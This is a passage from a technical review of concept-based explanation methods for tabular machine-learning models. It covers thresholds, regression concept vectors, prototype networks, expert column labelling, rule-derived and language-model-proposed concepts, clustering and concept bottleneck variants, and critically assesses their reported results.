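| 1.5 standard deviations above | 7% | 0.52 | 27% |

Cohen also expressed the loss in discarded cases. If the true correlation is 0.30, a study of 80 people has a 78% chance of detecting it from the original column. After a median split, the chance falls to 57%, which is equivalent to discarding 30 of the 80 people. A cut one standard deviation above the mean is equivalent to discarding 45.

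Real columns are not exactly normal, and Cohen expected the true multipliers to be up to 15% higher, but they can also be lower. Among the 612 participants in Morera and colleagues' first study, health literacy had a correlation of 0.30 with accuracy in reading food labels. After the split, the correlation was 0.14, while the formula predicts about 0.23. The drop was probably larger than predicted because the relationship was curved. Accuracy rose with literacy up to a score of about 6 and fell at 8 and 9. The cut between 6 and 7 was close to the peak, so the two groups had similar average accuracy.

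Splitting two correlated columns at a threshold can make one of them appear to have an effect it does not have. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 100 cases in which an outcome correlated 0.70 with one column and 0.35 with another, and the two columns correlated 0.50 with each other. A regression on the original columns gave the first a weight of 0.70 and the second a weight of zero. After they split both columns at the median, the second had a statistically significant effect. The split removed the differences within each half of the first column, and the second column carried some of that lost information. For jointly normal columns with these correlations, the expected weights after the split are about 0.52 and 0.10. An explanation that weighs "over 40" against "works long hours" could therefore credit working hours with part of the effect of age.

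How much the information lost to a threshold affects an explanation depends on the method. A concept bottleneck model loses all of that information. With TCAV, the network still receives the full column, and the threshold only determines which rows train the CAV. An analyst can leave out rows near the threshold so that both sets contain only clear cases, but the CAV then describes the contrast between very high and normal pressure and does not reflect borderline patients.

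A threshold loses little information when the outcome itself jumps at that value, as pension eligibility does at a legal age. It can also be a reasonable compromise when data are scarce. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* argues this for a coronary care unit where few patients had the outcome, since fitting a flexible curve takes more data than such a unit has. The argument covers only thresholds that doctors set in advance, not those found by searching the same few cases.

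### Directions for graded concepts

An analyst who wants to know how a model responds to rising blood pressure can avoid choosing a threshold. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced TCAV's classifier with a regression. They recorded the layer's activations and a measured value for each example, then used least squares to find the direction in which the value rises fastest. The sensitivity is again the gradient of the model's score multiplied by this direction. A positive sensitivity means that the score rises as the measured value increases.

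Suppose a layer has two activations, and the three patients above have (3, 2.5), (2.5, 3.5) and (7.5, 5). The regression fits their pressures of 139, 141 and 190 exactly:

pressure = 100 + 8a₁ + 6a₂

The weights (8, 6) have length 10, so the unit vector is (0.8, 0.6). A step of length 1 along it raises the fitted pressure by 10 mmHg, so a sensitivity of 0.5 would mean the model's score rises by 0.05 per mmHg. A classifier with a cutoff at 140 would have received only the labels no, yes, yes.

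To summarise many sensitivities, Graziani and colleagues proposed a score that takes their size into account:

Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

R² is the share of the measured value's variation that the regression captures. Br is therefore close to zero when the layer hardly represents the concept, or when the sensitivities vary widely around a small average. The researchers divide all the scores by the largest absolute value, so the strongest tested concept always scores 1 or −1, even if its effect is small.

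They tested the method on a network that detects tumours in images of breast tissue, using six measurements of cell nuclei as concepts. Higher texture contrast pushed the prediction towards "tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. The layer did not reliably represent the Euler number, a measure of holes in the nuclei, yet its effect was still significant under TCAV, though not under Br.

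This evidence comes from images, but the method needs only activations and a number for each example, and a table already contains those numbers. The method assumes that the concept increases steadily in one direction. It suits "higher blood pressure" but not "dangerous potassium level", because both very low and very high potassium are dangerous. A conjunction also has no single number to fit, unless someone invents a score for it.

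### A network that learns rules from medical tables

The methods so far start with a concept that an analyst has written down. In *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) instead built MEDIC, a network that learns both the intervals and the conjunctions. They adapted the idea from image classifiers that compare patches of a picture with typical patches from the training data.

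MEDIC divides each continuous column into three intervals, so that they can resemble the clinical ranges low, normal and high. The network learns a centre for each interval. During training, a value belongs partly to all three intervals, with more weight on those with nearer centres, so gradients can move the centres. After training, each value belongs only to the interval with the nearest centre, so the limits lie halfway between neighbouring centres. For example, centres at 3.60, 3.80 and 3.84 would put the limits at 3.70 and 3.82.

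The network then selects small groups of conditions, which Karolczak and Stefanowski call parts, and converts each part of a patient's record into a vector. It predicts the outcome from the distances between these vectors and a set of learned prototypes. The last stage of training replaces each prototype with the closest part of a real patient's record, so a user can read the prototype as a conjunction such as "bilirubin between 0.79 and 3.43 AND no enlarged liver".

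They tested MEDIC on three public datasets. Their measure was the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom the model identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the model clears):

| Dataset | Patients | MEDIC | XGBoost | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis | 312 | 0.689 | 0.684 | 0.656 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 158 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
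| Diabetes | 768 | 0.737 | 0.745 | 0.733 |

MEDIC was about as accurate as the alternatives. Its lead on the cirrhosis data is too small to mean much, because there were 312 patients and only 19 were in the rarest class. The kidney data hardly distinguish the models, since a random forest and an ordinary neural network also scored 1.000.

Karolczak and Stefanowski write that the learned limits often match clinical ones, but only some do. The lower limit for albumin, a blood protein, was 3.70 g/dL, close to the clinical limit of 3.5. But both limits for clotting time, 10.52 and 10.93 seconds, lie inside the normal range of 10 to 13, so a patient with a normal time of 11 seconds falls into the network's highest interval. The limits for the liver enzyme ALP were 3668 and 4113, more than 20 times the usual upper limit of normal. For copper, the lowest interval ended at −8.98, an impossible value,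 which left only two usable intervals. The network learns limits that separate these patients by outcome, and its training does not favor the ones that doctors use.

The conjunctions are also easy to misread, because a patient may not meet the conditions of the prototypes most similar to their record. Karolczak and Stefanowski list the closest prototypes for one patient who died. The closest, with a similarity of 0.864, has seven conditions, and the patient fails at least three of them. It requires that the liver not be enlarged, but the patient's was, and two of the patient's blood values were below the required ranges. The second closest has four conditions, of which the patient meets one. The network compares vectors and does not check whether the patient meets the conditions, so a doctor would be wrong to read these conjunctions as facts about the patient.

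### Conjunctions with too few rows

MEDIC found 14 different prototypes in the cirrhosis data, the longest with nine conditions. Each prototype matches the patient it came from but may match very few others. The number of possible combinations is the product of the number of values in each column. *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning* (Konstantinov and Utkin, 2024) counts combinations of concepts the same way. The ten columns that MEDIC divided into three intervals each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations, or about 189 per patient.

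Even a large table can have too few rows that meet two conditions at once. Suppose that 17% of the 48,842 people in the Adult dataset are under 25 and 1% have a doctorate. If the two were unrelated, about 83 people would meet both conditions. The real number would be far smaller, because few people finish a doctorate before 25.

A CAV from a handful of rows is unreliable even if the classifier separates the two sets perfectly. In a layer with 100 activations, a flat boundary can almost always separate five rows from 50 others, whichever five the analyst picks. Five rows also leave almost none to hold back for testing. The examples may also share another trait. If four of the five young doctorate holders work at universities, the CAV may partly represent university jobs.

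The analyst can loosen the rule, for example to "age < 30 AND education = Masters or Doctorate", which finds more people but describes a broader concept. The analyst can also compute separate CAVs for youth and for a doctorate. This avoids the shortage of examples but can miss anything the network does only when both are present. Pendyala and Choi's solution is to generate rows, which can supply as many examples as the analyst wants.

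An empty concept set can mean that a combination is rare or that it is impossible, and the analyst has to know which before generating examples. Expert rules can settle some cases. In Konstantinov and Utkin's method, an expert writes rules that link the concepts, and the network gives zero probability to every combination that breaks them. In their example with two species of woodpecker, two head colours and three bill shapes, one rule excludes two of the 12 combinations. A similar rule for a census table could exclude 17-year-olds with doctorates, so that the analyst doesn't generate rows for a combination that no real person has.

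## How can experts define concepts that no single column records?

Each condition added to a conjunction makes a concept narrower. "Anxiety" needs a rule that becomes broader with each condition, because it may appear in one patient's record as a diagnosis of generalised anxiety and in another's as a prescription for lorazepam. Joining the conditions with OR does this, but someone has to list them. A psychiatrist could quickly name a few of the relevant codes, but finding the rest among a thousand columns would be slow.

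### Labelling columns instead of rows

In the method of Lage and Doshi-Velez, the expert answers questions about columns and never has to review a patient. Each column counts how often one diagnosis, drug or procedure code appears in a patient's record. A concept is a list of columns, and a patient has the concept if at least one column on the list is above zero:

c = 1(Ax ≥ 1)

Here x holds the patient's counts, and A has a 1 for each listed column and a 0 for every other, so Ax is the total count over the listed columns. The symbol 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Medical researchers often define a condition by requiring a minimum total of relevant codes, and Lage and Doshi-Velez simplified this by setting the minimum to one.

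Four invented patients show what happens when a list grows from one column to two:

| Patient | Generalised anxiety | Lorazepam | Insomnia | "Anxiety" from the first column | "Anxiety" with lorazepam added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | no | no |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |

The expert first names one seed column for each concept, such as the code for generalised anxiety. The program then proposes other columns one at a time, and the expert accepts or rejects each. A logistic regression predicts the outcome from the concepts, and the program refits it after every acceptance.

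To choose a proposal, the program temporarily adds each untried column to the list and measures how accurate the outcome predictions become. It also estimates how likely the expert is to accept each column, based on the columns the expert has already judged. A column gets a high score if it tends to appear in the same patients' records as accepted columns, and a low score if it tends to appear with rejected ones. From the most predictive 5% of columns, the program proposes the one with the highest estimated chance of acceptance.

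The two scores work better together than alone. Insomnia may predict a psychiatric outcome about as well as anxiety does, so a program using only predictiveness would keep proposing insomnia codes for an anxiety concept. A program using only similarity would find near-synonyms of the seed column and miss patients whose codes rarely occur with it. For example, type 1 and type 2 diabetes belong to one concept but affect different patients. Lage and Doshi-Velez built an artificial dataset with both problems and allowed four proposals per concept. Concept accuracy, the share of correct concept labels, was 99.4% with both scores, 97.8% with predictiveness alone and 89.2% with similarity alone.

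### Tests with simulated experts

A realistic test used the records of 9,802 patients with depression, each described by 989 columns. The task was to predict whether a doctor would prescribe an atypical antipsychotic within a year of the patient's first antidepressant. The data were balanced so that both outcomes were equally common, which means guessing would be right half the time.

Nobody had labelled these patients with concepts, so the first author wrote the "true" definitions with advice from a psychiatrist. Each was a list of codes, and the concepts were anxiety (11 codes), addiction, hospital visits and being female. The researchers removed the recorded sex from the table, so the definition of "female" had to rely on indirect signs such as codes for pregnancy and mammograms. They also simulated the expert with a program that accepted a column if it was on the true list.

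These are the results after ten proposals per concept:

| Method | Concept accuracy | Outcome accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Column labelling | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Topic model, which groups columns that occur together, guided by the user | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Concept classifiers trained on labelled patients | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression on a few columns | – | 0.59 |
| Neural network | – | 0.64 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | – | 0.67 |

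Column labelling recovered the concepts best, but the test favoured it. The true concepts had the form c = 1(Ax ≥ 1), which neither of the other concept methods uses. The simulated expert also never accepted a wrong column, so the only errors in the concept labels were patients whom the concept missed. A real expert would also make the opposite error, labelling patients with a concept they don't have. Lage and Doshi-Velez point out that a column can seem to belong to a concept and still make its definition worse.

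Doctors prescribe lorazepam for seizures as well as anxiety, so a list for anxiety that includes it would count some patients with epilepsy as anxious. The only fix this form of definition allows is removing the column, because adding columns can only bring in more patients. The hand-made list for "female" includes the diagnosis code 721.0, a kind of arthritis in the neck, which seems to be a mistake. It was probably included because the disease's name contains the word "cervical".

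Using concepts also reduced accuracy somewhat, as often happens with bottleneck models. The random forest beat guessing by 17 percentage points, while the column-labelling model beat it by only 11. The gap was wider on a second dataset, where the task was to predict from word counts in reviews whether a restaurant had good ratings. The random forest scored 0.94 on that task, and the column-labelling model scored 0.78.

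A finished list can also supply the concept set and control set for TCAV, so an analyst could use it to examine a network that someone else trained. Lage and Doshi-Velez did not try this.

### Labels from existing fraud rules

Some organisations have already written down much of what their experts know, in the form of rules. Belém and colleagues work at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, and their data on online payments recorded which fraud rules each payment had triggered. They linked each rule to one or more of 14 concepts, using the rule's written description, and domain experts checked the links. The paper gives two examples:

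| Rule | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Order contains risky product styles | Suspicious items |
| User tried *n* different cards last week | Suspicious customer, suspicious payment |

A payment that triggers both rules gets all three concepts. It is labelled "suspicious payment" if it triggers any rule linked to that concept. This is the same OR as in column labelling, with rules in place of columns. The rules let Belém and colleagues label all of the roughly 6 million payments, rather than only the few that people had labelled.

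The rule-derived labels overlapped little with the human ones, so the researchers did not want to rely on them alone. They trained concept bottleneck models to predict the 14 concepts and, from them, fraud. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks, where α sets how much fraud detection counts:

total error = α × fraud error + (1 − α) × concept error

They compared three training strategies:

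- **Human labels only.** The network learns from 842 payments that people had labelled. This is the baseline.
- **Two stages.** The network first learns from about 4.8 million payments with rule-derived concepts. The researchers then freeze its early layers, so that it does not lose what it has learned, and adjust the last layers on the human-labelled payments, either alone or mixed with rule-labelled ones.
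- **Mixed from the start.** The network learns from small batches of payments in which 10% have human labels and the rest have rule-derived ones.

For fraud, they measured the share of frauds caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%. For concepts, they used mean average precision, which is 100% when the network ranks every correct concept above every wrong one. They trained many networks with each strategy, so most of the results are ranges:

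| Training | Frauds caught | Concept precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | about 15% at best | above 50% for only six networks |
| First stage only (rule-derived labels) | mostly above 50% | mostly 20–30% |
| Two stages, with mixed labels in the second | 45–80% | 28–40% or 45–60%, higher with more human labels |
| Mixed from the start | mostly above 54% | better than the first stage alone, worse than two stages |

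The network that best balanced the tasks was trained in two stages, with only human labels in the second. The paper's summary reports improvements of 9.26% for concepts and 417.8% for fraud detection. Both are relative to the baseline trained on 842 payments, not differences in percentage points. If the baseline caught 15% of frauds, a 417.8% improvement would mean catching about 78%. A 9.26% improvement would raise a concept precision of 54% to 59%.

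The large gain in fraud detection is weak evidence for the value of the rule-derived concepts. Belém and colleagues write that it is unsurprising, since the baseline saw so few payments. All 6 million payments already had correct fraud labels, so a network could have learned fraud detection from all of them and concepts from only the 842. The paper does not include this comparison, which would have shown how much the rule-derived labels contributed. The 9.26% is more relevant, but part of it may also come from the extra fraud labels, which help the network's early layers learn useful patterns.

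### Expert time, transparency and error

For the psychiatric data, column labelling needed four seed columns and at most 40 yes-or-no answers. Lage and Doshi-Velez cite user studies in which people labelled a column in a fraction of the time they needed for a row. Without a program to select the questions, experts have much more to review. *PHEONA* (2025) describes a project on the lasting effects of COVID-19 in which a clinician spent several weeks reviewing 6,569 coded entries for 151 symptoms. Linking rules to concepts is probably the quickest method where experts have already spent the time writing the rules, but a hospital without such rules would have to write them first.

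A column list is also easier to check. A doctor can see why a patient counts as anxious by looking up which listed code appears in the record. Feedzai's links between rules and concepts are just as readable, but the network is only trained to approximate the labels they produce. It can give a payment a high score for "suspicious payment" when no linked rule has fired, in which case the links don't explain the score.

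Labels derived from rules are wrong wherever the rules miss a case. Suppose the only rule linked to "suspicious payment" flags customers who try several cards. A thief who uses one stolen card will not trigger it, so the payment gets the label "not suspicious", and the network learns from that label as if an analyst had assigned it. The human-labelled payments can correct such errors only if they include similar cases, and 842 payments cannot cover many kinds of fraud. An incomplete column list causes the same kind of error, but a reader can see which column is missing.

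Experts don't always agree on what belongs on a list. *Phecoder* cites a comparison of three hand-made lists of diagnosis codes for attempted suicide, tested on the same patients. Of the patients whose survey answers indicated an attempt, one list found 30.7% and another found 56.3%. Concept sets built from different lists would therefore differ in many of their members, and even the best list missed over 40% of cases. Some of the people it missed may have no relevant code in their records, so no list could find them.

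Specialist knowledge also matters more for some conditions than for others. *Clinical Research Informatics*, a review of work from 2023, summarises a study of definitions written by data experts without clinical training. Their definitions worked better for infectious diseases and cancers than for mental health, so defining "anxiety" probably requires a psychiatrist.

### Concepts proposed by language models

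A language model is trained on enough medical text to connect lorazepam with anxiety, so it could draft a definition for an expert to correct. Several studies from 2026 used language models to write rules from the names of a table's columns. Most tested how well the rules predict an outcome, not whether an expert would accept them.

In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the names and types of the columns and asked for single conditions, each with a confidence from 1 to 10. For diabetes, it proposed "glucose < 140" with confidence 10 and "BMI < 30" with confidence 9, without seeing any patient data. The program then used a few labelled rows to arrange the conditions into a small decision tree, and the language model reviewed the tree's predictions. With two labelled rows per class, the trees were right 75% of the time on average over eight datasets,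 compared with 68% for logistic regression and 70% for the best competing method.

Language models get much of their information from the names of columns and classes. In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues asked four language models to classify rows directly, with and without these names. Hiding the names lowered accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points over six datasets. Memorised data probably does not explain the whole difference, because some of the datasets appeared after the models' training or contained artificial records. But a model would learn little from headings such as "V17", and *Columbo* found that language models keep making similar mistakes when they expand abbreviated headings.

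Rules can also combine several columns. In *Zero-Shot Tabular Learning via Hypergraph Reasoning with LLMs*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o descriptions of the columns and the task, along with a few unlabelled rows. GPT-4o wrote 20 rules for each class, such as "insulin > 150 AND BMI > 30" for diabetes. The method then predicted each row's class from the number of rules the row met. Its average AUC over nine datasets, including Adult, was 0.736, compared with 0.665 for a method that asks a language model about each row separately.

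GPT-4o also defined groups of similar rows. One was an "insulin-resistant transition group", with insulin between 70 and 175 and a BMI above 27. Such a group is close to what this report calls a concept. When the program let rows in the same group influence one another's predictions, the average AUC rose to 0.751. With random groups of the same sizes it fell to 0.728, so the groups capture something relevant to the outcomes. Lee and colleagues did not ask doctors whether they would recognise the insulin-resistant group.

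A language model can also revise its concepts based on which predictions were wrong. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) tested this on applications for home equity credit. From labelled examples, the language model wrote ten yes-or-no features for a logistic regression. One was "short history with recent activity", defined as a first credit account less than 100 months old and at least three accounts opened in the last year. No single column records this, and a loan officer can check the definition. Accuracy was 65.3% with the first set of features and 69.0% after revision. That difference is uncertain because the accuracy of the first set varied by several points between test samples. When the language model classified the applications directly, its accuracy was 50.7%, about the same as guessing.

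Another of its features shows how a bad column name can make a concept misleading. The model described "months since last illegal trade between 0 and 12" as "recent illegal-trade activity". In credit reports, a "trade" is an account. The original data had a column for the months since the last delinquency, or late payment, and "illegal trade" appears to be a garbled version of that name. An applicant reading this explanation would think the bank suspected a crime.

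### Comparing the proposals with expert definitions

*Richer database context improves LLM-generated EHR phenotyping algorithms* (Ye, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models select the same patients as an expert definition. Eight systems wrote database queries to find people with type 2 diabetes. When the models had little information about the database, none of their queries ran on real hospital records without changes. With detailed codebooks, all the queries did, and they found more than 90% of the patients who met the expert definition.

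However, the queries also selected many patients who did not meet it. Ye and colleagues summarise both kinds of error with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The system that did best on artificial records scored 0.99 on them but only 0.64 on the real ones. Since it found over 90% of the right patients, a score of 0.64 means that about half of those it selected were wrong. Using only the diagnosis codes for diabetes scored 0.54, so the models improved slightly on the obvious definition.

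*Stronger Than You Think* (2025) found a similar pattern in text data, where labelling rules written by GPT-4o covered more examples but were generally less precise. If language models tend to include too much, experts would correct this by rejecting bad proposals, as in column labelling. Experts can also help by writing clearer definitions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations into Executable EHR*, Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026) had two models turn experts' definitions of five conditions into queries, and found that unclear documentation caused more problems than the models' own limits.

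In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) had real experts review an AI agent's proposals, though the concepts were yes-or-no questions about clinical notes rather than table columns. The task was to predict which children with a head injury had a traumatic brain injury. The agent chose five concepts, and a team of an emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists reviewed them over four rounds.

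The first five concepts gave an AUC of 0.92, but the team found serious problems with two of them. One was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, which depends on how the doctor writes as well as on the child's condition. The other was "brain bleed", which doctors usually discover only from the scan that the prediction is meant to help them decide whether to order. Many of the children had come from another hospital where doctors had already made the diagnosis. The team removed everyone with earlier scan results, which reduced the number of children with a brain injury from 400 to 304.

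In the second round, a normal coma score raised the predicted risk, so the team had the program reject concepts whose effect went against medical expectations. After the third round, they found that the model had an AUC of 0.71 at one hospital and 0.93 at the other, so they gave the two hospitals equal weight. The final model had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.80 at the hospital where the earlier model had done worse. A model built from an unrevised list of risk factors had an overall AUC of 0.88. The flawed concepts from the first round had the highest AUC of all four rounds, so a program that selected concepts only by how well they predict would have kept them.

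## Can clustering or a trained network supply the concepts?

Listing columns, linking rules to concepts and reviewing a language model's proposals all take an expert's time. A program can instead search for concepts in the table itself, or in a network trained on it, and leave people to name what it finds. Several such methods go by the name of grouping, but they group different things:

| What the method groups | What counts as a concept | Example |
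|---|---|---|
| Rows | A type of case | People in their twenties with low incomes |
| Columns | A number computed from related columns | "Location", computed from a home's city, district and coordinates |
| Activations in a network | A unit that certain rows activate | A unit that is active for unmarried people under 23 who work short hours |

Searching for concepts with clustering or a trained network requires little or no knowledge of what the columns mean, but naming the concepts does. A plausible name may fit only part of what the program found.

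### Clusters of rows

A clustering program divides rows into groups whose members are close together. One common method, k-means, searches for groups that minimize the total squared distance between each row and its group's average. The rows in one group can serve as the concept set and the remaining rows as the control set.

The clusters depend on the units of the columns, because the distances between rows do. Take six invented people:

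| Person | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | $30,000 |
| 2 | 24 | $31,000 |
| 3 | 23 | $58,000 |
| 4 | 63 | $32,000 |
| 5 | 61 | $60,000 |
| 6 | 65 | $59,000 |

With income in dollars, the best two clusters are people with low incomes (1, 2 and 4) and people with high incomes (3, 5 and 6). If we record the same incomes in thousands of dollars, the best two are the young (1, 2 and 3) and the old (4, 5 and 6), because the total squared distance is then about 1,019 for the split by age and 2,147 for the split by income.

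If we instead divide each column by its standard deviation, about 20 years and $14,000, the totals become 5.2 for the split by age and 5.4 for the split by income. The split by age still has the lower total, but the difference is so small that a few different people in the table could reverse the result. Scaling stops the choice of units from deciding the clusters, but it assumes that 20 years matter as much as $14,000, which we cannot confirm from the data. The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters. With four, the program would divide both the young people and the older people into those with low incomes and those with high incomes.

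A cluster is only a list of rows, so it still needs a description. One way to produce a description is to train a short decision tree to predict which rows belong to the cluster, then read off its tests. For the young cluster above, the single test "age < 42.5" is enough. With many columns, a short tree usually gives only an approximate description. Suppose a cluster in Adult has 5,000 people, and the best short description is "age < 28 AND hours < 35". If 4,500 people in the table match it and 3,600 of them are in the cluster, the description covers 72% of the cluster, and 20% of the people it selects are not in the cluster.

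The analyst can then use the cluster's rows for the CAV, but the name "young part-timers" will be wrong for 28% of the concept set. If they instead use the people who meet the description, the name is accurate, but the concept is now an ordinary predicate that the clustering only helped to suggest. The predicate is usually better because a reader can check who it includes.

Clustering input rows also ignores the model that the analyst wants to explain. Hill, Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) instead cluster the vectors that a concept embedding model, a variant of the concept bottleneck model, uses to represent concepts in each training example. They found that these vectors capture concepts missing from the training labels. Their method, Concept Excavation, turns the clusters into labels for new concepts and retrains the model with those labels. Clustering these vectors avoids comparing years with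 dollars, although training gives the vectors a scale of their own. The new labels record only which examples belong together, so a person still has to work out what those examples have in common.

### Groups of columns

A cluster of rows describes a type of person or case, whereas a group of columns describes an aspect for which every row has its own value, such as a home's location. *Concept Tree* (2019) defined concepts as intuitive groups of columns, which either an expert chooses or a program finds from correlations. The method builds these groups into a decision tree that imitates another model. It was meant to make such trees easier to understand when many columns are correlated, and the first experiments used FRED-MD, a large table of US economic indicators.

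Correlation does not reliably show which features are related in meaning. Clustering by correlation would not group the codes for type 1 and type 2 diabetes, because they rarely appear in the same patient's record. In the Adult dataset, age and being married are correlated, but a group containing both would have no obvious name.

Duong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CAT*, leave the grouping to the user, who sorts the columns with the help of their names and documentation. Nobody has to label any rows or decide what value a concept should have. For 275,598 Airbnb listings with 126 columns, the researchers made six groups:

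| Group | Number of columns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amenities | 100 | Wifi, kitchen, heating |
| Host | 7 | Time as a host, response rate |
| Listing | 3 | Minimum and maximum nights |
| Reviews | 7 | Cleanliness, communication |
| Property | 4 | Room type, bedrooms |
| Location | 5 | City, district, longitude |

A small neural network for each group receives only that group's columns and outputs a single number. A polynomial then combines the six numbers into a predicted price. In the simpler version, it contains each number, its square, and the product of every pair, all with learned weights. These are some of the terms:

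price = 2.28 × property × location + 2.15 × amenities × location + 1.73 × location + 0.96 × property + …

The products let one concept's effect depend on another, so an extra bedroom can add more to the price in an expensive district. With six concepts, the formula has 28 terms, including a constant. The same kind of formula on all 126 columns would have 8,128 terms, too many to read.

Duong and colleagues compared CAT with other models on four tables. The results below are for the version that also multiplies three concepts together. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each column and adds up the results:

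| Model | Airbnb prices (error) | Reoffending (accuracy) | Diabetes (accuracy) | Activity from phone sensors (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 0.546 | 67.9% | 83.0% | 98.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.634 | 67.1% | 82.7% | 98.7% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.544 | 66.0% | 82.6% | 98.4% |
| XGBoost | 0.513 | 67.1% | 82.6% | 98.0% |

CAT compressed 126 columns into six numbers and still predicted almost as well as an ordinary network, though XGBoost predicted Airbnb prices better than either. CAT's lead of 0.8 percentage points on reoffending is tiny, equal to about five of the roughly 617 people in the test set. On the Airbnb data, CAT had about 53,000 learned weights, compared with 2.6 million for a competing model that multiplies individual columns together. The comparison left out concept bottleneck models because they need labels that these tables lack.

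### What the name of a column group covers

In CAT, the user names each concept before training. The network for "location" receives only the location columns, so the name is certain to describe its inputs. Bottleneck models don't generally offer this guarantee. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports tests that hid either the part of an input that a concept refers to or an irrelevant part. In models that take their concepts from a language model instead of human labels, which part was hidden made almost no difference to the concept predictions. Those predictions evidently relied on information outside the relevant part.

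But the name "location" does not explain what the number measures. It could reflect distance from the city centre, the general price level of the country, or some mixture. The sign of a concept's number is also arbitrary, so the weight of −0.46 on the host number in the Airbnb formula does not show that better hosts charge less. If the host network had output the opposite number, the weight would be +0.46, and the predictions would be identical as long as every weight on a product of host with another concept also changed sign. Reversing both the host and the listing numbers makes every single-concept weight and every product weight in the formula positive, so the minus signs come from the direction in which training happened to set those two scales.

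Duong and colleagues found that location and property had the most influence on price, and they take this as a sign that CAT reasons much as people do. The ranking is plausible, but it doesn't show which of the 100 amenities matter or whether the location number rises towards the city centre. To find out, a user would have to vary the columns in a group and see how the group's number changes.

A broad group can also hide which of its features the model relies on. For the reoffending data, Duong and colleagues put age, sex and race into one group called "demographic", and prior offences, the severity of the charge and time in custody into another. If the demographic group has a large effect, a reader cannot tell whether the model relies on age or on race. Separate groups would make this clear, but there would be more concepts.

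*TabCBM*, a concept bottleneck model for tables, can learn its concepts during training, whether people have labelled some of the concepts or none. *TabCBM* presents its definition of a tabular concept as the first, although *Concept Tree* had offered one four years earlier. The researchers tested whether the model could discover concepts they already knew, using both artificial and real tables. Some of the artificial tables imitated single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is in individual cells. The model found important concepts in them, and its predictions matched or beat those of the best existing methods. An expert could also improve its predictions by correcting concepts it had got wrong.

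Recovering a known concept is better evidence than a list of plausible names, because the result can be compared with a right answer. A hospital without concept labels has no such answer, so its doctors would have to interpret each learned concept themselves. Success on artificial tables doesn't show that they would interpret it correctly.

### Attention masks and names from GPT-4

The columns in a group can also change from row to row. TabNet, a neural network for tables, makes each prediction in several steps. At each step it computes a mask, a list of weights that determines how much each column counts for that row. The columns with large weights form a group for that step. The masks are hard to read because they spread weight over many columns and overlap.

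*InterpreTabNet* (Si, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) changed the training to reward masks that differ from each other. It measures the difference with KL divergence, which is large when two masks put their weight on different columns. A stronger reward gives sparser masks but eventually lowers accuracy, so a search procedure looks for a compromise. On Adult, the network used four masks, and for a given person, the columns that stood out in one mask did not stand out in the others.

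The accuracy on Adult was 87.4%, compared with 85.6% for the original TabNet and 86.6% for XGBoost. On a table of telephone customers, however, the sparser masks lowered accuracy from TabNet's 76.2% to 73.0%, while XGBoost reached 77.3%. On a physics dataset, both versions of TabNet reached only about 53%, compared with 72.7% for XGBoost.

Si and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to describe the masks. The prompt contained a description of the dataset, the main columns in each mask, and two worked examples from other datasets. GPT-4 returned an interpretation for each mask and another for all the masks together.

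GPT-4 names a concept from the columns that a mask highlights, without access to the network's computation that turns their values into a prediction. If a mask highlights occupation and weekly hours, GPT-4 can reasonably call the group "work", but it cannot tell whether the network treats long hours as a sign of high income or only uses hours to identify part-time students. The name may also be wrong for some people, because each person's row has its own mask.

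The researchers surveyed 20 graduate students with a background in machine learning. Thirteen chose InterpreTabNet's masks from among five methods as the best way to see which columns were important. In a second survey, 12 of the 20 found GPT-4's interpretation more relevant and reasonable when it was based on InterpreTabNet's masks than on TabNet's. If all the students had chosen at random, 12 or more would have preferred InterpreTabNet about a quarter of the time. The researchers did not ask in either survey whether the interpretations were correct.

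Other checks support the masks more than the names. On artificial data with known relevant columns, InterpreTabNet outperformed existing methods in four of six cases. When GPT-4 picked the important Adult columns without any masks, it chose eight of the 14, so the masks supply information that GPT-4 lacks. GPT-4's interpretations changed little when the researchers wrote prompts from the viewpoints of different experts. The researchers regard this as evidence of robustness, but the interpretations would also change little if GPT-4 relied mostly on what the column names suggest.

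A designer who wants stable names could fix the column groups in advance, as in CAT, and have the masks weight whole groups. "Location" would then refer to the same columns for every row, though the network could no longer form groups that nobody had thought of.

### Units from a sparse autoencoder

Concepts might also come from the activations of a trained network, but a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to try to separate them. This is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a longer list in which many entries are zero. The aim is for each entry, or unit, to have a single meaning.

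They first train an ordinary network. For Adult, its last hidden layer has 32 activations, h, and the autoencoder turns them into 64 units, u:

u = ReLU(Mh + b)

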